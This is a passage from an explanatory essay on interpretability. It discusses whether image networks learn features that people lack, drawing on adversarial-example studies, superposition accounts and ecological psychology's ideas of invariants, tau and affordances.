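In one version they chose t at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule that labelled every dog, for example, "cat". To a person, either training set looks like normal photographs with the wrong labels. The table gives the new classifiers' accuracy on ordinary test photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, and from a restricted version of ImageNet, a much larger collection.

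| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new classifiers do much better than the 10 per cent that guessing would score on CIFAR-10, because images with the same label share a pattern. In the random version, the altered photographs labelled "cat" show frogs, ships, trucks and everything else, so their visible contents don't predict the label. They share only the faint pattern that step 3 added, which the first classifier had learned to associate with cats. Ordinary photographs of cats contain that pattern too, because the first classifier learned it from them. The new classifier can therefore recognise cats even though hardly any of its training images labelled "cat" showed one.

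In the random version, step 3 might also shift the visible features slightly towards the target class, and a classifier could learn from those traces. Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement by Gabriel Goh showing that such leakage can produce a small amount of accuracy. The fixed rule deals with this problem because every image labelled "cat" now looks like a dog. A classifier that learned from shape alone would call every dog in the test a cat and get nothing right. The classifier was 43.7 per cent accurate, so the faint patterns often outweighed shapes that suggested a different class.

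The experiment also helps explain why attacks transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule set. The designs that learned more from it were also fooled more often by the first network's adversarial examples, as one would expect if transfer comes from shared features.

The result is strong evidence that networks use predictive information that people don't notice. But the experiment tests non-robust features together rather than isolating any one of them, so it can't show whether the network has many distinct unfamiliar features or one large weighted sum. The result also makes a classifier's decisions harder to explain, because an explanation that mentions only ears and fur may be easy to read but leave out much of what determined the output. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network as long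 as the network relies on such features.

### Tests from 2026

The main result has held up since 2019, although networks and attacks have changed a lot. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and obtained accuracies of 62.0 per cent with random labels and 33.4 per cent with a fixed rule. They also repeated a variation that Preetum Nakkiran devised in 2019, in which the attacker looks for changes that fool one network but leave the outputs of other networks with the same design unchanged. Classifiers trained on these images scored 11.3 and 7.8 per cent, about the same as guessing.

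This supports the shared-pattern explanation, since a new network learned something from the altered images only when the alterations also affected other networks. It also shows that some adversarial examples do not depend on a real pattern. Crawford and colleagues call these adversarial bugs, meaning errors specific to one set of weights. When they cropped, flipped or slightly rotated the images, the network labelled about 86 per cent of the bugs correctly again, but still mislabelled about 95 per cent of ordinary adversarial examples.

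The share of successful attacks that had little effect on the other networks depended on how much the attacker could change the image. It was about 40 per cent when each pixel value could change by up to 3 brightness steps, and almost zero when the limit was 8 steps. An adversarial example alone is therefore poor evidence that a network uses a real pattern people do not perceive, particularly when the change is very small.

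Crawford and colleagues found a weakness in another of the 2019 experiments. Ilyas and colleagues had also built a "robust" training set from images that produced the same activations in an adversarially trained network as the originals did. Ordinary training on this set gave a classifier some resistance to attack, which suggested that the non-robust features had been removed. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the classifier was right 42.2 per cent of the time under a weak attack, compared with 3.7 per cent for an ordinary one. Under a stronger attack it was right only 2.0 per cent of the time, compared with 61.6 per cent for an adversarially trained network, so it had still learned non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues conclude that a dataset doesn't determine which features a network will learn from it, because the features also depend on how the network processes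 its input.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-label test on five sets of medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. Accuracy was above chance on all five, and on one set of tissue images it was 59 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for guessing.

Non-robust features can also cause errors when nobody is attacking the network. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone was right on 10 per cent of them, and the adversarially trained one alone was right on 4.3 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that misleading fine detail in the second group "jams" the ordinary network. When they filtered out the finest detail, the ordinary network got 31.8 per cent of that group right.

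That figure probably overstates the effect. The group consists entirely of photographs the ordinary network got wrong, so the network's accuracy on it starts at zero and changing the pictures can only improve it. Many of the photographs may be borderline cases. Consistent with this, the paper also reports that trimming 2 per cent from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from the group, but about as many others took their place.

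In a further, more informative test, Zhang and colleagues transplanted the fine detail from jammed photographs into photographs that both networks had classified correctly. The wrong label carried over only 0.17 per cent of the time. If the detail worked independently of the rest of the picture, as a patch of texture would, it should often have produced the same wrong label in its new surroundings. At least some non-robust features therefore seem to depend on how fine detail lines up with the rest of the picture, which would make them harder to describe to a person than a texture.

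All three groups studied classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels. Their results don't show how much large models trained on both text and pictures rely on the same kind of pattern.

### Concepts people lack, or no concepts at all

If networks use such patterns, they may have concepts that people lack. Freiesleben thinks they do, and gives the example of a network that tells sweaters from shoes. The network could use the shapes that define the two classes, other cues that people use, such as pleats and laces, or a texture that is typical of sweaters but that people ignore.

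Engineers often adapt a network trained for one task to a different task, using little new data. Freiesleben argues that this would fail if the network had learned only accidental patterns in its first dataset. He also points to TCAV, a 2018 method that trains a probe for a chosen concept and then intervenes along the probe's direction. TCAV showed that one network relied on red to recognise fire engines, and that another associated aprons with women. Like any probe, it can't reveal a concept that nobody has, so Freiesleben relies on the work of Ilyas and colleagues for such concepts.

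He also speculates that, for prediction alone, there are probably many more useful concepts that people don't use than ones they do. This is plausible, because people need concepts that they can remember, teach and apply quickly, and a network doesn't. But no experiment has counted either kind, and it isn't obvious how one could.

A predictive feature can also be a bad basis for a decision. Even if a network associates a panda's fur with gibbons, the shape of the animal should count for more. In another of Freiesleben's examples, people with more pets may be more likely to repay their loans, so a bank's model may approve an applicant for buying a bird. The pattern is real, but buying a bird doesn't make anyone more creditworthy. Freiesleben concludes that networks often fail to learn which features matter most and which ones are causes.

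He also denies that networks store concepts in single units. In 2017 Bau and colleagues matched units of image networks with concepts by comparing the regions where a unit was active with the regions people had marked for the concept. They counted an overlap of 4 per cent as a match, and even their best examples reached only about 30 per cent. In a follow-up study, removing the matched units lowered accuracy on the relevant class by about 8 per cent on average. One would expect a larger drop if a unit really represented "aeroplane".

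Freiesleben's doubt about single units now seems to apply less generally, because Arora and colleagues' results on sparse neurons in language models make single units more promising than they seemed in 2023. A sparse neuron still need not match a concept, and SAE entries do not automatically pass Freiesleben's test. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) applied the test to a Llama 3.1 model in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* and found that the effect of changing an entry depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context.

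Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, doubts that networks have concepts, human or otherwise. He adopts a modest account on which concepts are stable but open to revision, work even when the thing they represent is absent, and combine with one another. For example, a dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat seems to combine one concept of that individual with two concepts of what it can be. Boge thinks networks show too little of this flexibility, and make errors that are too strange, to have concepts. He says they instead have functional concept proxies, which are internal structures that give a network some of the abilities a concept gives a person but fail in certain circumstances, in ways that show they are not concepts.

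Boge's problem is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. A network has a Clever Hans problem when it succeeds through a cue that won't work elsewhere, such as the snow behind the wolves. Boge describes the opposite case, in which a network trained on a huge and poorly understood dataset succeeds through features that do work on new cases, but scientists have no concepts for those features. They can then use the network to make predictions without understanding why it succeeds.

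Boge's leading example is AlphaFold2, which outperformed about 100 rival methods in a 2020 contest to predict the shapes of proteins. In two thirds of the test cases it was as accurate as laboratory measurement. This is good evidence that a network can succeed where scientists can't state the rule, but weaker evidence that the network uses unfamiliar features, because, as Boge points out, the designers built in information about evolution, physics and geometry. AlphaFold2 might combine thousands of familiar quantities in a calculation too long for anyone to follow. Scientists would then have all the concepts in the calculation but no summary of it.

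*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on AI alignment, predicts that advanced systems will end up with roughly the human concepts of dogs, tables and people, because there may be no better way to predict what people will call a dog than to use the features people use. It predicts alien concepts in physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing their own concepts with better ones. Adversarial examples cast some doubt on the prediction about everyday concepts, since the classifiers that Ilyas and colleagues studied used non-human features for such categories. The prediction could still be right for much more capable systems, but classifying dogs accurately doesn't by itself show that a network has the human concept of a dog.

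### Artefacts that still predict

A pattern can help a network predict labels without corresponding to anything in the objects it classifies. Buckner compares non-robust features with lens flares and the Gibbs phenomenon. A lens flare is a streak or disc that appears in a photograph when bright light scatters inside the lens. Its position indicates where the sun is, even when the sun is outside the frame, but the streak or disc is not part of the landscape. The Gibbs phenomenon is a set of ripples that appears beside a sharp edge when a computer rebuilds the edge from a limited number of smooth waves. The ripples reliably indicate an edge, but they are not part of the object.

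The network uses the patterns Buckner has in mind, unlike method artefacts, which are false features that an interpretability method can produce. He asks whether these patterns exist in the world or result from the way cameras, files and networks process it.

Accuracy alone can't settle this, as Buckner explains using a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald found so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". People expect future emeralds to be green, but past observations alone don't justify this. W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that picks out useful properties. Buckner points out that this justifies trust in human categories but doesn't rule out others. A network's strange features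 may be another good starting point for science, or they may be artifacts, like lens flares in a photograph.

One way to find out is to change how the images are made and see whether the features still work. Mouton and colleagues tested their networks on medical images after adding noise, blur, compression and other distortions. On the tissue images, the ordinary network's score fell from 88.6 to 24.9 per cent, while the adversarially trained network's fell from 76.1 to 45.8. The ordinary network, which used non-robust features, was better on clean images and much worse on distorted ones, as one would expect if those features came from the imaging process. However, blur also destroys real fine detail in the tissue. Images of the same tissue from different microscopes would make a better test, because a real pattern in the tissue should appear in all of them.

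Even if Buckner is right about many of these features, they could still be informative. Telescopes add spikes to images of bright stars, and astronomers who know that the spikes come from the telescope can use them to locate the stars. Scientists who use neural networks would need similar knowledge, but Buckner argues that they don't yet have a theory of which artefacts these networks produce.

### The explanation from superposition

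Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to interference between overlapping features inside the network. This interference is normally small because only a few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate hundreds of them together.

If 200 features each have a dot product of 0.1 with the "gibbon" direction, activating each at 0.05 adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 to the gibbon reading, as much as a clear picture of a gibbon might. On this account, the static could work even if the network had no non-human features, by slightly activating features for bark, gravel, wool and many other familiar things. The static would look like noise because these features have nothing in common except their overlap with "gibbon".

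The best evidence comes from toy networks. Gorton and Lewis compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and found that networks with more superposition were easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not change superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image network, but they found that SAEs reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which they took as a sign of less superposition. Strong attacks also activated 2.8 times as many SAE features in the last layer as clean images did. Both findings fit their account, but a network that had simply stopped using non-robust features would probably also be easier to reconstruct.

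Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the mechanism more directly. They calculated the best possible attack on a toy network from the directions of its features, and real attacks closely matched it. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. They also found an explanation for why attacks on one network often work on another. When the features in the training data occurred independently, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When the features were strongly correlated, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98 per cent transferred.

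They then trained image classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and used the last layer's weights to predict the side effects of each attack. For example, an attack that changes the prediction from "truck" to "car" might also lower the score for "horse". The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the ten classes were represented in two dimensions. With ten dimensions it was 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. Superposition in earlier layers may have contributed to those attacks, but the researchers conclude only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

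The explanation from superposition has more difficulty with the mislabelled training set. Gorton and Lewis suggest, without testing it, that a new network can learn something useful from the altered images because they contain interfering combinations of useful features. If they are right, the same combinations must occur in ordinary photographs of the target class, or learning them wouldn't help in the final test. Such a combination would be a regularity that predicts the label and that people don't notice, even if every feature in it were familiar. The explanation therefore makes the network's features less alien, but it still relies on patterns that people don't notice.

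The two accounts may also describe the same process. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store. Elimadi trained toy networks on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which represented non-robust features. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity tested, even where ordinary training kept all 100.

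The set-up nearly guarantees this outcome. The strong features are 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the limit on the attack grows with the size of the whole input, which comes mostly from the strong features. The attacker can therefore change the input by about five times the largest value a weak feature takes. A network loses very little by ignoring features that small, whether or not they resemble the faint patterns in photographs. To test the proposal on a real image network, researchers would first have to identify its non-robust features one by one, which none of these experiments has done.

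## The ecological view of features as attunement to an environment

Many flowers have ultraviolet markings that guide honeybees to the nectar. People can't see the markings, but that isn't a fault in their eyes, since they don't live on nectar as bees do. Ecological psychology, which the American psychologists James and Eleanor Gibson developed from the 1950s onwards, holds that researchers who want to know what any animal perceives should first find out what its surroundings contain and what it does in them. Some philosophers now want to study neural networks in the same way. If they are right, a network's features should match human concepts only as far as the network and people deal with the same surroundings for the same purposes.

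### Structure in the light

Theories of vision have usually started from the image on the retina, which is small, flat and upside down. Many different scenes could produce the same image, so the brain would have to work out the real one from memory and inference. Michaels and Carello (1981), in *Direct Perception*, blame this problem on the habit of treating vision as a series of snapshots. A photograph of a car doesn't show whether it is driving forwards or backwards, but two photographs do, if the viewer knows which came first. The eye receives a continuous stream of light, and the viewer can walk around to get more.

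The Gibsons' theory starts with light. Coal, paper and mirrors reflect light differently, so the light that reaches any point in a room has a structure that depends on what is in the room. *Ecological psychology is radical enough* (Segundo-Ortin, Heras-Escribano and Raja, 2019) repeats James Gibson's example of a lit room filled with dense fog. Plenty of light still reaches the eye, but it has no structure, so the person sees nothing of the room. In this theory, "information" means structure of that kind, which an animal can use to perceive its surroundings.

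The most useful structure is what Gibson called an invariant, a pattern that stays constant while other things change. In "Three Blind Mice", the second and third notes have 0.891 and 0.794 times the frequency of the first. One person might sing the three notes at 440, 392 and 349 vibrations per second, and another might sing them an octave lower, at 220, 196 and 175. The two versions share no notes, but the ratios are the same, and listeners hear the same tune.

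A style of change can also be an invariant. In 1973 Gunnar Johansson filmed people in the dark with small lights attached to their main joints. Viewers saw a random scatter of dots while the person stood still, but recognized a human being as soon as the person walked. Later studies found that viewers could also tell the walker's sex, and sometimes who it was. The film showed no outline of a body, so the viewers must have relied on how the dots moved relative to one another.

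Ecological psychologists say that an invariant specifies a state of affairs when a law of nature ties the invariant to that state alone. On flat ground, for example, the horizon crosses every object at the height of the observer's eyes. If a quarter of a lamp post appears below the horizon, the post is four times the observer's eye height, or 6.4 metres for someone whose eyes are 1.6 metres above the ground. The proportion is the same from any distance, so the observer can judge the post's height without knowing how far away it is.

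### Affordances and learning

Measuring the lamp post's height in units of the observer's own body is typical of the theory. An affordance is something that the surroundings offer a particular animal, such as a surface to walk on or a cliff to fall off. A mug affords grasping to a person, because of the size of the hand and the position of the thumb, but not to a dog. In *The Theory of Affordances*, Gibson suggests what he calls a radical hypothesis, that the layout of surfaces may constitute what they afford, so that to perceive the surfaces is already to perceive what one can do with them.

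Michaels and Carello describe how C. S. Holling used the geometry of a praying mantis's foreleg to calculate the diameter of prey it could grip best. Mantises attacked prey of about that size most often. A biologist could describe one mantis's category of prey in millimetres, but the range would be different for a mantis of another size, so the category that mantises share is closer to "prey that fits the foreleg".

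In *Perceptual learning* (1955), the Gibsons favoured the view that experience makes people sensitive to differences that were there all along, rather than enriching bare sensations with memories. This growing sensitivity is usually called attunement. Spelke (2024), in *Eleanor Jack Gibson*, a memoir of the psychologist, describes her view of people and animals as lifelong learners who discover more and more of the world's structure.

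Some of an animal's attunement to its environment comes from evolution. Frogs everywhere eat insects, so a frog can be born with a visual system that responds to them. But a gosling can't be born knowing what its own mother looks like, so it has evolved to follow the first large moving thing it sees, which is normally its mother. Michaels and Carello compare learning to evolution because, in their view, both change the animal so that it perceives better, and neither adds entries to a store of knowledge. This account is controversial for human memory, but it fits an artificial neural network rather well, since training changes the weights and doesn't normally create a separate list of facts.

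### Time to contact

The best-known invariant in the theory concerns collisions. Suppose an object of width S is at distance D and comes straight towards the eye at a constant speed v. If it isn't too close, the angle it takes up in the field of view, measured in radians, is approximately

θ = S / D.

As the distance shrinks, the angle grows at the rate

dθ/dt = S·v / D².

Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

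θ / (dθ/dt) = (S / D) · (D² / (S·v)) = D / v.

The width cancels out. What remains is distance over speed, which is the time until the object arrives. Ecological psychologists call the ratio tau.

For a car 2 metres wide, 40 metres away and approaching at 10 metres per second, θ is 2/40 = 0.05 and grows at 2 × 10/40² = 0.0125 per second. The ratio of θ to its growth rate is 4 seconds. A second later the car is 30 metres away, θ is 0.067, its growth rate is 0.022 per second, and the ratio is 3 seconds.

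A model car 20 centimetres wide, 4 metres away and approaching at 1 metre per second produces the same angle, 0.05, and the same rate of growth, 0.0125, as the real car. A system that receives only these two numbers gets the right time for both cars but can't tell them apart, so it can't be representing the size, distance or speed of either.

A researcher studying such a system might train probes for size, distance and speed, because those are the quantities in a physics textbook. The probes would fail on a fair set of examples, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the system doesn't register approaching objects. It is also unclear whether tau counts as a human concept. "How long until it hits me" is a familiar idea, but people were dodging things long before anyone described the ratio of an angle to its rate of growth. Segundo-Ortin and colleagues cite studies of diving gannets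 as evidence that animals guide their movements by tau.

Tau is reliable only in the right environment. A balloon 20 centimetres wide that hangs 4 metres away and swells by 5 centimetres a second also produces 0.05 and 0.0125, although it isn't coming any closer. If the car brakes, the ratio is still 4 seconds at the moment the driver touches the pedal, even if the car will stop well short. An animal can rely on tau because most things that expand in its view are solid objects approaching it.

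Segundo-Ortin and colleagues go further, saying that when a dog runs in front of a car, detecting tau is enough for the driver to perceive whether to brake or swerve. That seems too strong. Suppose the dog is one second away and the car can slow down by 8 metres per second every second. At 10 metres per second, the dog is 10 metres away and the car can stop in 6.25. At 30 metres per second, the dog is 30 metres away but the car needs 56 metres to stop. Tau is the same in both cases, so the driver also needs some information about speed, perhaps from how fast the road surface streams past.

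### Instruments that measure a compound quantity

A system can measure a complicated quantity directly, although many people find it obvious that it must first measure simple quantities and calculate from them. Runeson (1977), in *On the possibility of "smart" perceptual mechanisms*, gives the example of the polar planimeter, a draughtsman's tool that measures the area of a shape on paper. The user fixes one end of a jointed arm to the table, sets the dial to zero and traces the outline with the other end. A small wheel under the arm partly rolls and partly skids, and when the tracer returns to its starting point the dial shows the area.

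The wheel rolls only when the arm moves sideways. When an arm of length L moves sideways by a distance s, it sweeps over an area of L·s. Tracing the far side of the shape adds area and tracing the near side subtracts it, which leaves the area inside the outline. With a 20-centimetre arm, tracing a rectangle of 6 by 10 centimetres rolls the wheel a net 3 centimetres, which gives an area of 20 × 3 = 60 square centimetres.

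The planimeter measures area well without ever measuring the sides of the rectangle, and Michaels and Carello point out that it is bad at measuring length. Someone who assumed that area has to come from length would have to explain how the device turns poor measurements of length into an excellent measurement of area. It would seem to need some clever internal correction. Michaels and Carello think psychologists created the same puzzle when they found that people judge simple properties of a stimulus badly and complicated properties of the world well.

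Runeson called the planimeter a smart instrument, meaning one with a few specialised parts that exploit the peculiarities of one task. He contrasted it with rote instruments, which have many parts of a few simple types. A user can adapt a rote instrument to new tasks by changing how its parts work together. The blog post *Runeson on rote versus smart mechanisms* (2010) objects that nerve circuits look like rote instruments. The objection applies even more clearly to artificial networks, which consist of thousands of neurons that differ mainly in their weights.

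The planimeter shows that a device can reach an answer without using the quantities people use to define it. It doesn't show that perception involves no calculation, because a network that found tau would have to register the angle and its rate of growth somewhere and combine them, which most people would call a calculation.

### Applying the theory to networks

Trained networks are usually said to be hard to understand because they have too many parts. In *Black Boxes and Theory Deserts*, Faries and Raja think that cognitive scientists who use networks as models of the brain also have the wrong theory. These scientists look for computations and representations, but their theory puts hardly any limit on what a network could be computing or representing. Ecological psychology is much more restrictive. For example, it holds that only tau, the ratio of an object's optical size to its rate of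 expansion, matters for judging when the object will arrive, and that colour, outline and contrast are irrelevant. Faries and Raja therefore recommend that researchers first build a training set that contains the relevant invariant and then study how the network responds to it.

Their argument has a gap, because a network may find an easier solution. If every car in the training videos is 2 metres wide and drives at 10 metres per second, the time to contact is simply 0.2/θ, where θ is the car's visual angle. A network can then get every answer right without registering how fast the angle grows. But for a motorcycle 0.8 metres wide, 40 metres away and moving at the same speed, a network using this formula will output 10 seconds when the right answer is 4. Faries and Raja say that a network must be detecting tau if it is a good model of the brain, but the researcher is trying to find out whether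 it is a good model.

The example does support the more general idea that a network's environment shapes its features. In a world of identical cars, visual angle specifies time to contact, and the network has become attuned to that world. If the training videos contained vehicles of all sizes and speeds, visual angle would no longer be enough, and tau would be worth learning.

Faries and Raja also propose a test. In some experiments, researchers found that a tau value calculated from people's brain activity as an object approached was coupled to the object's tau. If a network models the same ability, its overall activity should show the same coupling. Faries and Raja describe their proposal as strictly theoretical so far and accept that it doesn't explain how a network detects an invariant. The closest thing to a demonstration they cite is a 2021 proof by Tsao and Tsao that two invariants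 in the changing light are enough to separate objects and track them. The proof shows that the information is available, but not that trained networks use it.

Davies-Barton, Raja and colleagues, in *Debt-free intelligence*, apply the theory to autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. It can't copy everything, so it has to exploit regularities in the data, and it does so without labels. (The sparse autoencoders that interpretability researchers use are relatives, but their "surroundings" are the activations of another network.)

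The paper criticizes the common description of the brain as a receiver of coded messages. A receiver needs a codebook, just as someone reading dots and dashes needs to know Morse code. But an animal that needs a codebook before it can perceive anything can't have acquired the codebook by perceiving. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of unexplained assumption a loan of intelligence. An autoencoder seems to avoid the loan, since it starts without a codebook and still learns a useful summary of its data.

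Engineers build assumptions into autoencoders, for instance that only a few causes are at work in any one example. Davies-Barton and colleagues reply that these are conditions under which an autoencoder works, and that it doesn't need to believe them. They quote the psychologist William Warren's example of a water beetle larva, which hunts prey that floats on the surface of a pond. Because light in a pond comes from above, an eye spot and a circuit that steers towards light are enough to bring the larva to its food, and the larva doesn't need to assume anything about where light comes from.

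They place autoencoders in a class that Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) described in *Direct Fit to Nature*. *Direct Fit to Nature* proposes that brains and large networks succeed by closely fitting an enormous number of examples, without working out the rules that generated them. To see how this could work, suppose we plot x² at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and join neighbouring points with straight lines. Between 0 and 1, the lines are accurate to within 0.0025, but extending the last line to x = 2 gives 2.9, while the right answer is 4. The lines fit well within the range of the examples even though nothing in them corresponds to squaring.

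Such a network could be very accurate without containing a feature for the rule that a scientist would give. The proposal is plausible for much of what networks do, and it would explain why they often fail on unusual inputs. It is less obviously compatible with invariants. Tau is a simple rule that works for objects of any size, whereas a system uses direct fitting when it has no such rule. Davies-Barton and colleagues admit that they don't know what a network would be interpolating when an object looms.

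### Changing the environment: texture and shape

Researchers can test the ecological view by changing what a network learns from while keeping its design the same. If the view is right, the network's features should change too, and they should become more like human concepts when the new environment rewards the distinctions people rely on.

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment of this kind in *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*. They made pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, and asked people and networks what each picture showed. When people named either the shape or the texture, they named the shape 96 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on ordinary photographs, did so only 22 per cent of the time.

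The researchers then repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. A cat kept its outline, but brushstrokes unrelated to cats replaced its fur. The same network design, trained from scratch on these pictures, chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. It had never seen ordinary photographs, but its top five guesses still included the right answer for 83 per cent of them. The network trained on ordinary photographs scored 16 per cent by the same measure on the repainted ones.

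This is good evidence that training images can change which type of feature a network learns. It doesn't clearly distinguish the ecological view from its rivals, since John Wentworth also expects surroundings to influence which natural abstractions a mind picks. The human preference for shape also needs a further explanation, because the textures around people are just as informative as the ones in photographs.

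An ecological psychologist would answer that people do more with objects than name them. Shape determines whether someone can grasp a thing, sit on it or walk around it, while a network that labels photographs needs only features that predict the label. The answer is reasonable, but it makes the prediction harder to test, because one can always attribute a mismatch between a network and people to some difference in what they do.

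Less drastic changes to the training images also affect whether networks rely on shape or texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that networks relied more on shape after training with blur, noise and distorted colours, all of which occur in natural viewing. Random cropping, a routine training step that often cuts off part of an outline, made networks rely more on texture.

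Newer networks have come much closer to people without training on repainted photographs. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) reported a shape bias of 87 per cent for ViT-22B, an image network with 22 billion weights. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2024) used Imagen, a system built to generate pictures from text, as a classifier and measured a shape bias of 99 per cent, slightly above the human score. These systems differ from ResNet-50 in size, design, data and task, so the figures can't show which difference mattered, but they do show that neural networks don't inevitably have a strong preference for texture.

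Models that combine vision and language provide a neater test of the role of the task. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025) kept the weights and pictures the same and changed only the wording of the instruction, which shifted shape bias between 49 and 72 per cent. The result looks like a case of what Michaels and Carello call "attention", the control of what an animal detects out of everything available to it. It is also a reason not to treat a bias score as a fixed fact about a model.

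The score also ignores answers that name neither of the two conflicting classes. If a network names the shape for 150 pictures, the texture for 550 and something else for 300, its shape bias is 150/700, or 21 per cent. In *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Not Biased Towards Texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed different cues from pictures one at a time instead of setting them against each other. They found that ordinary image networks depend mostly on local shape, such as small pieces of contour. A network can therefore use shape and still lack the human concept of an animal's overall form. A score of 99 per cent shows that a system's choices agree with people's on these pictures, but it is little evidence of which features led to those choices.

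### Whether anything can be an invariant

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the most influential objection to Gibson's theory in *How Direct Is Visual Perception?* (1981). If anything can count as an invariant, a Gibsonian can say that people recognise shoes by picking up the invariant property of being a shoe, which all shoes share. This kind of explanation works for every possible case, so it explains nothing. Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued that an animal which detects a pattern in the light still has to infer the object from the pattern.

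Some of the theory's supporters give grounds for this complaint. Michaels and Carello assume that all objects one can sit on structure light in some common way, but they rely on an invariant that nobody has found to describe it.

The best reply to the charge of triviality is that an invariant needs a law. On this account, tau specifies time to contact because geometry connects the two, while no comparable law connects being a shoe with a pattern of light. Michaels and Carello add the useful requirement that anyone who claims an invariant must name the changes that leave it the same, which a person can do for tau and the melody. But this reply limits what the theory covers, because most everyday concepts look more like "shoe" than like tau. Nobody has written down a law that links light to chairs, or to the wolves and huskies that networks classify.

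Interpretability research faces the same danger. Saying that a network has become attuned to whatever dogs have in common would be true of any network that recognises dogs. To say something informative, a researcher has to describe the pattern independently and show which changes the network ignores. Davies-Barton and colleagues suggest that networks could help, since researchers could train autoencoders on natural scenes, look for the regularities the autoencoders exploit, and test whether people use them too.

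### Networks without bodies, and text as surroundings

Perception in Gibson's theory involves movement. Segundo-Ortin and colleagues stress that an invariant appears only when something changes, and that animals usually cause the change themselves. In one set of experiments, people judged the length of a rod they couldn't see by wielding it. They relied on its resistance to turning, which they could feel only by turning it. A network that classifies photographs can't handle an object or view it from another angle. A still picture also lacks tau, which depends on how fast an object's image expands.

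Video solves part of the problem. Faries and Raja, like Davies-Barton and colleagues, favour training data that change over time, and a network could learn tau from film of approaching cars. But the network wouldn't choose where to point the camera. It is also hard to say what a photograph affords a classifier, whose only action is to produce a label. If a picture of a cat affords saying "cat", the word "affordance" has lost its connection with bodies and needs. The theory seems to fit robots and systems that steer vehicles much better than classifiers.

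Language models raise a different difficulty because text, by Gibson's standard, doesn't specify the world it describes. Physics links an approaching car to the light it reflects, but the word "car" refers to cars only by human convention. Gibson remarked that light and sound from the environment can't lie and that only people do. Someone can write that a car is coming when none is.

Text does have a lot of reliable structure, though. An opening bracket usually has a closing one, and a web request follows a strict format. A defender could therefore treat text as a language model's environment, which people built just as they built chairs and roads. On this view, language models should learn the distinctions that writers mark with words, but also regularities of text that readers never notice. They should be worst at learning concepts that people acquire through physical activity and seldom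 write about. The extension is sensible, but it gives up the lawful connection between information and the world that was supposed to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn.

### Detecting without representing

Ecological psychologists and interpretability researchers may disagree less than they seem to, although the former reject the idea that the brain builds internal representations and the latter look for representations in networks. Segundo-Ortin and colleagues follow a strict definition on which a state has content only if it can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. Tree rings have no content by this definition, because they vary with the age of a tree but can't be wrong about it. In their view, the patterns an animal detects lack content for the same reason.

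Much of what a probe finds is a correlation of this kind, which an ecological psychologist can accept without calling the activation a representation. The evidence Faries and Raja ask for is also a correlation between a network's activity and a quantity in its input. They would look at the activity of the whole network, whereas most interpretability researchers look for a neuron or a direction. Experiments could show which level is more informative.

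The ecological view has more trouble accounting for mistakes. When a network classifies a husky in the snow as a wolf, the ecological explanation is that it detected the snow correctly, but in surroundings where snow doesn't specify wolves. That explains this particular error well, but it is also natural to say that the network misrepresented the husky. Engineers want to know whether the network has any internal state that stands for the husky and could be wrong about it, and the ecological view discourages that question.

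The dispute makes little practical difference to testing whether a network uses tau. Researchers could find the activity that varies with tau in a network that controls a vehicle, then change that activity while keeping the road ahead the same. If the vehicle then brakes earlier or later, the network was using that activity to time its braking, whether or not anyone calls it a representation.

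## The view that many features are made by the measuring method

A researcher who looks for tau knows in advance what to look for, but in feature discovery, a method usually produces thousands of directions and someone names them afterwards. If the method also produces directions that can be named convincingly when the network has learned nothing, the names are weak evidence about what any network has learned.

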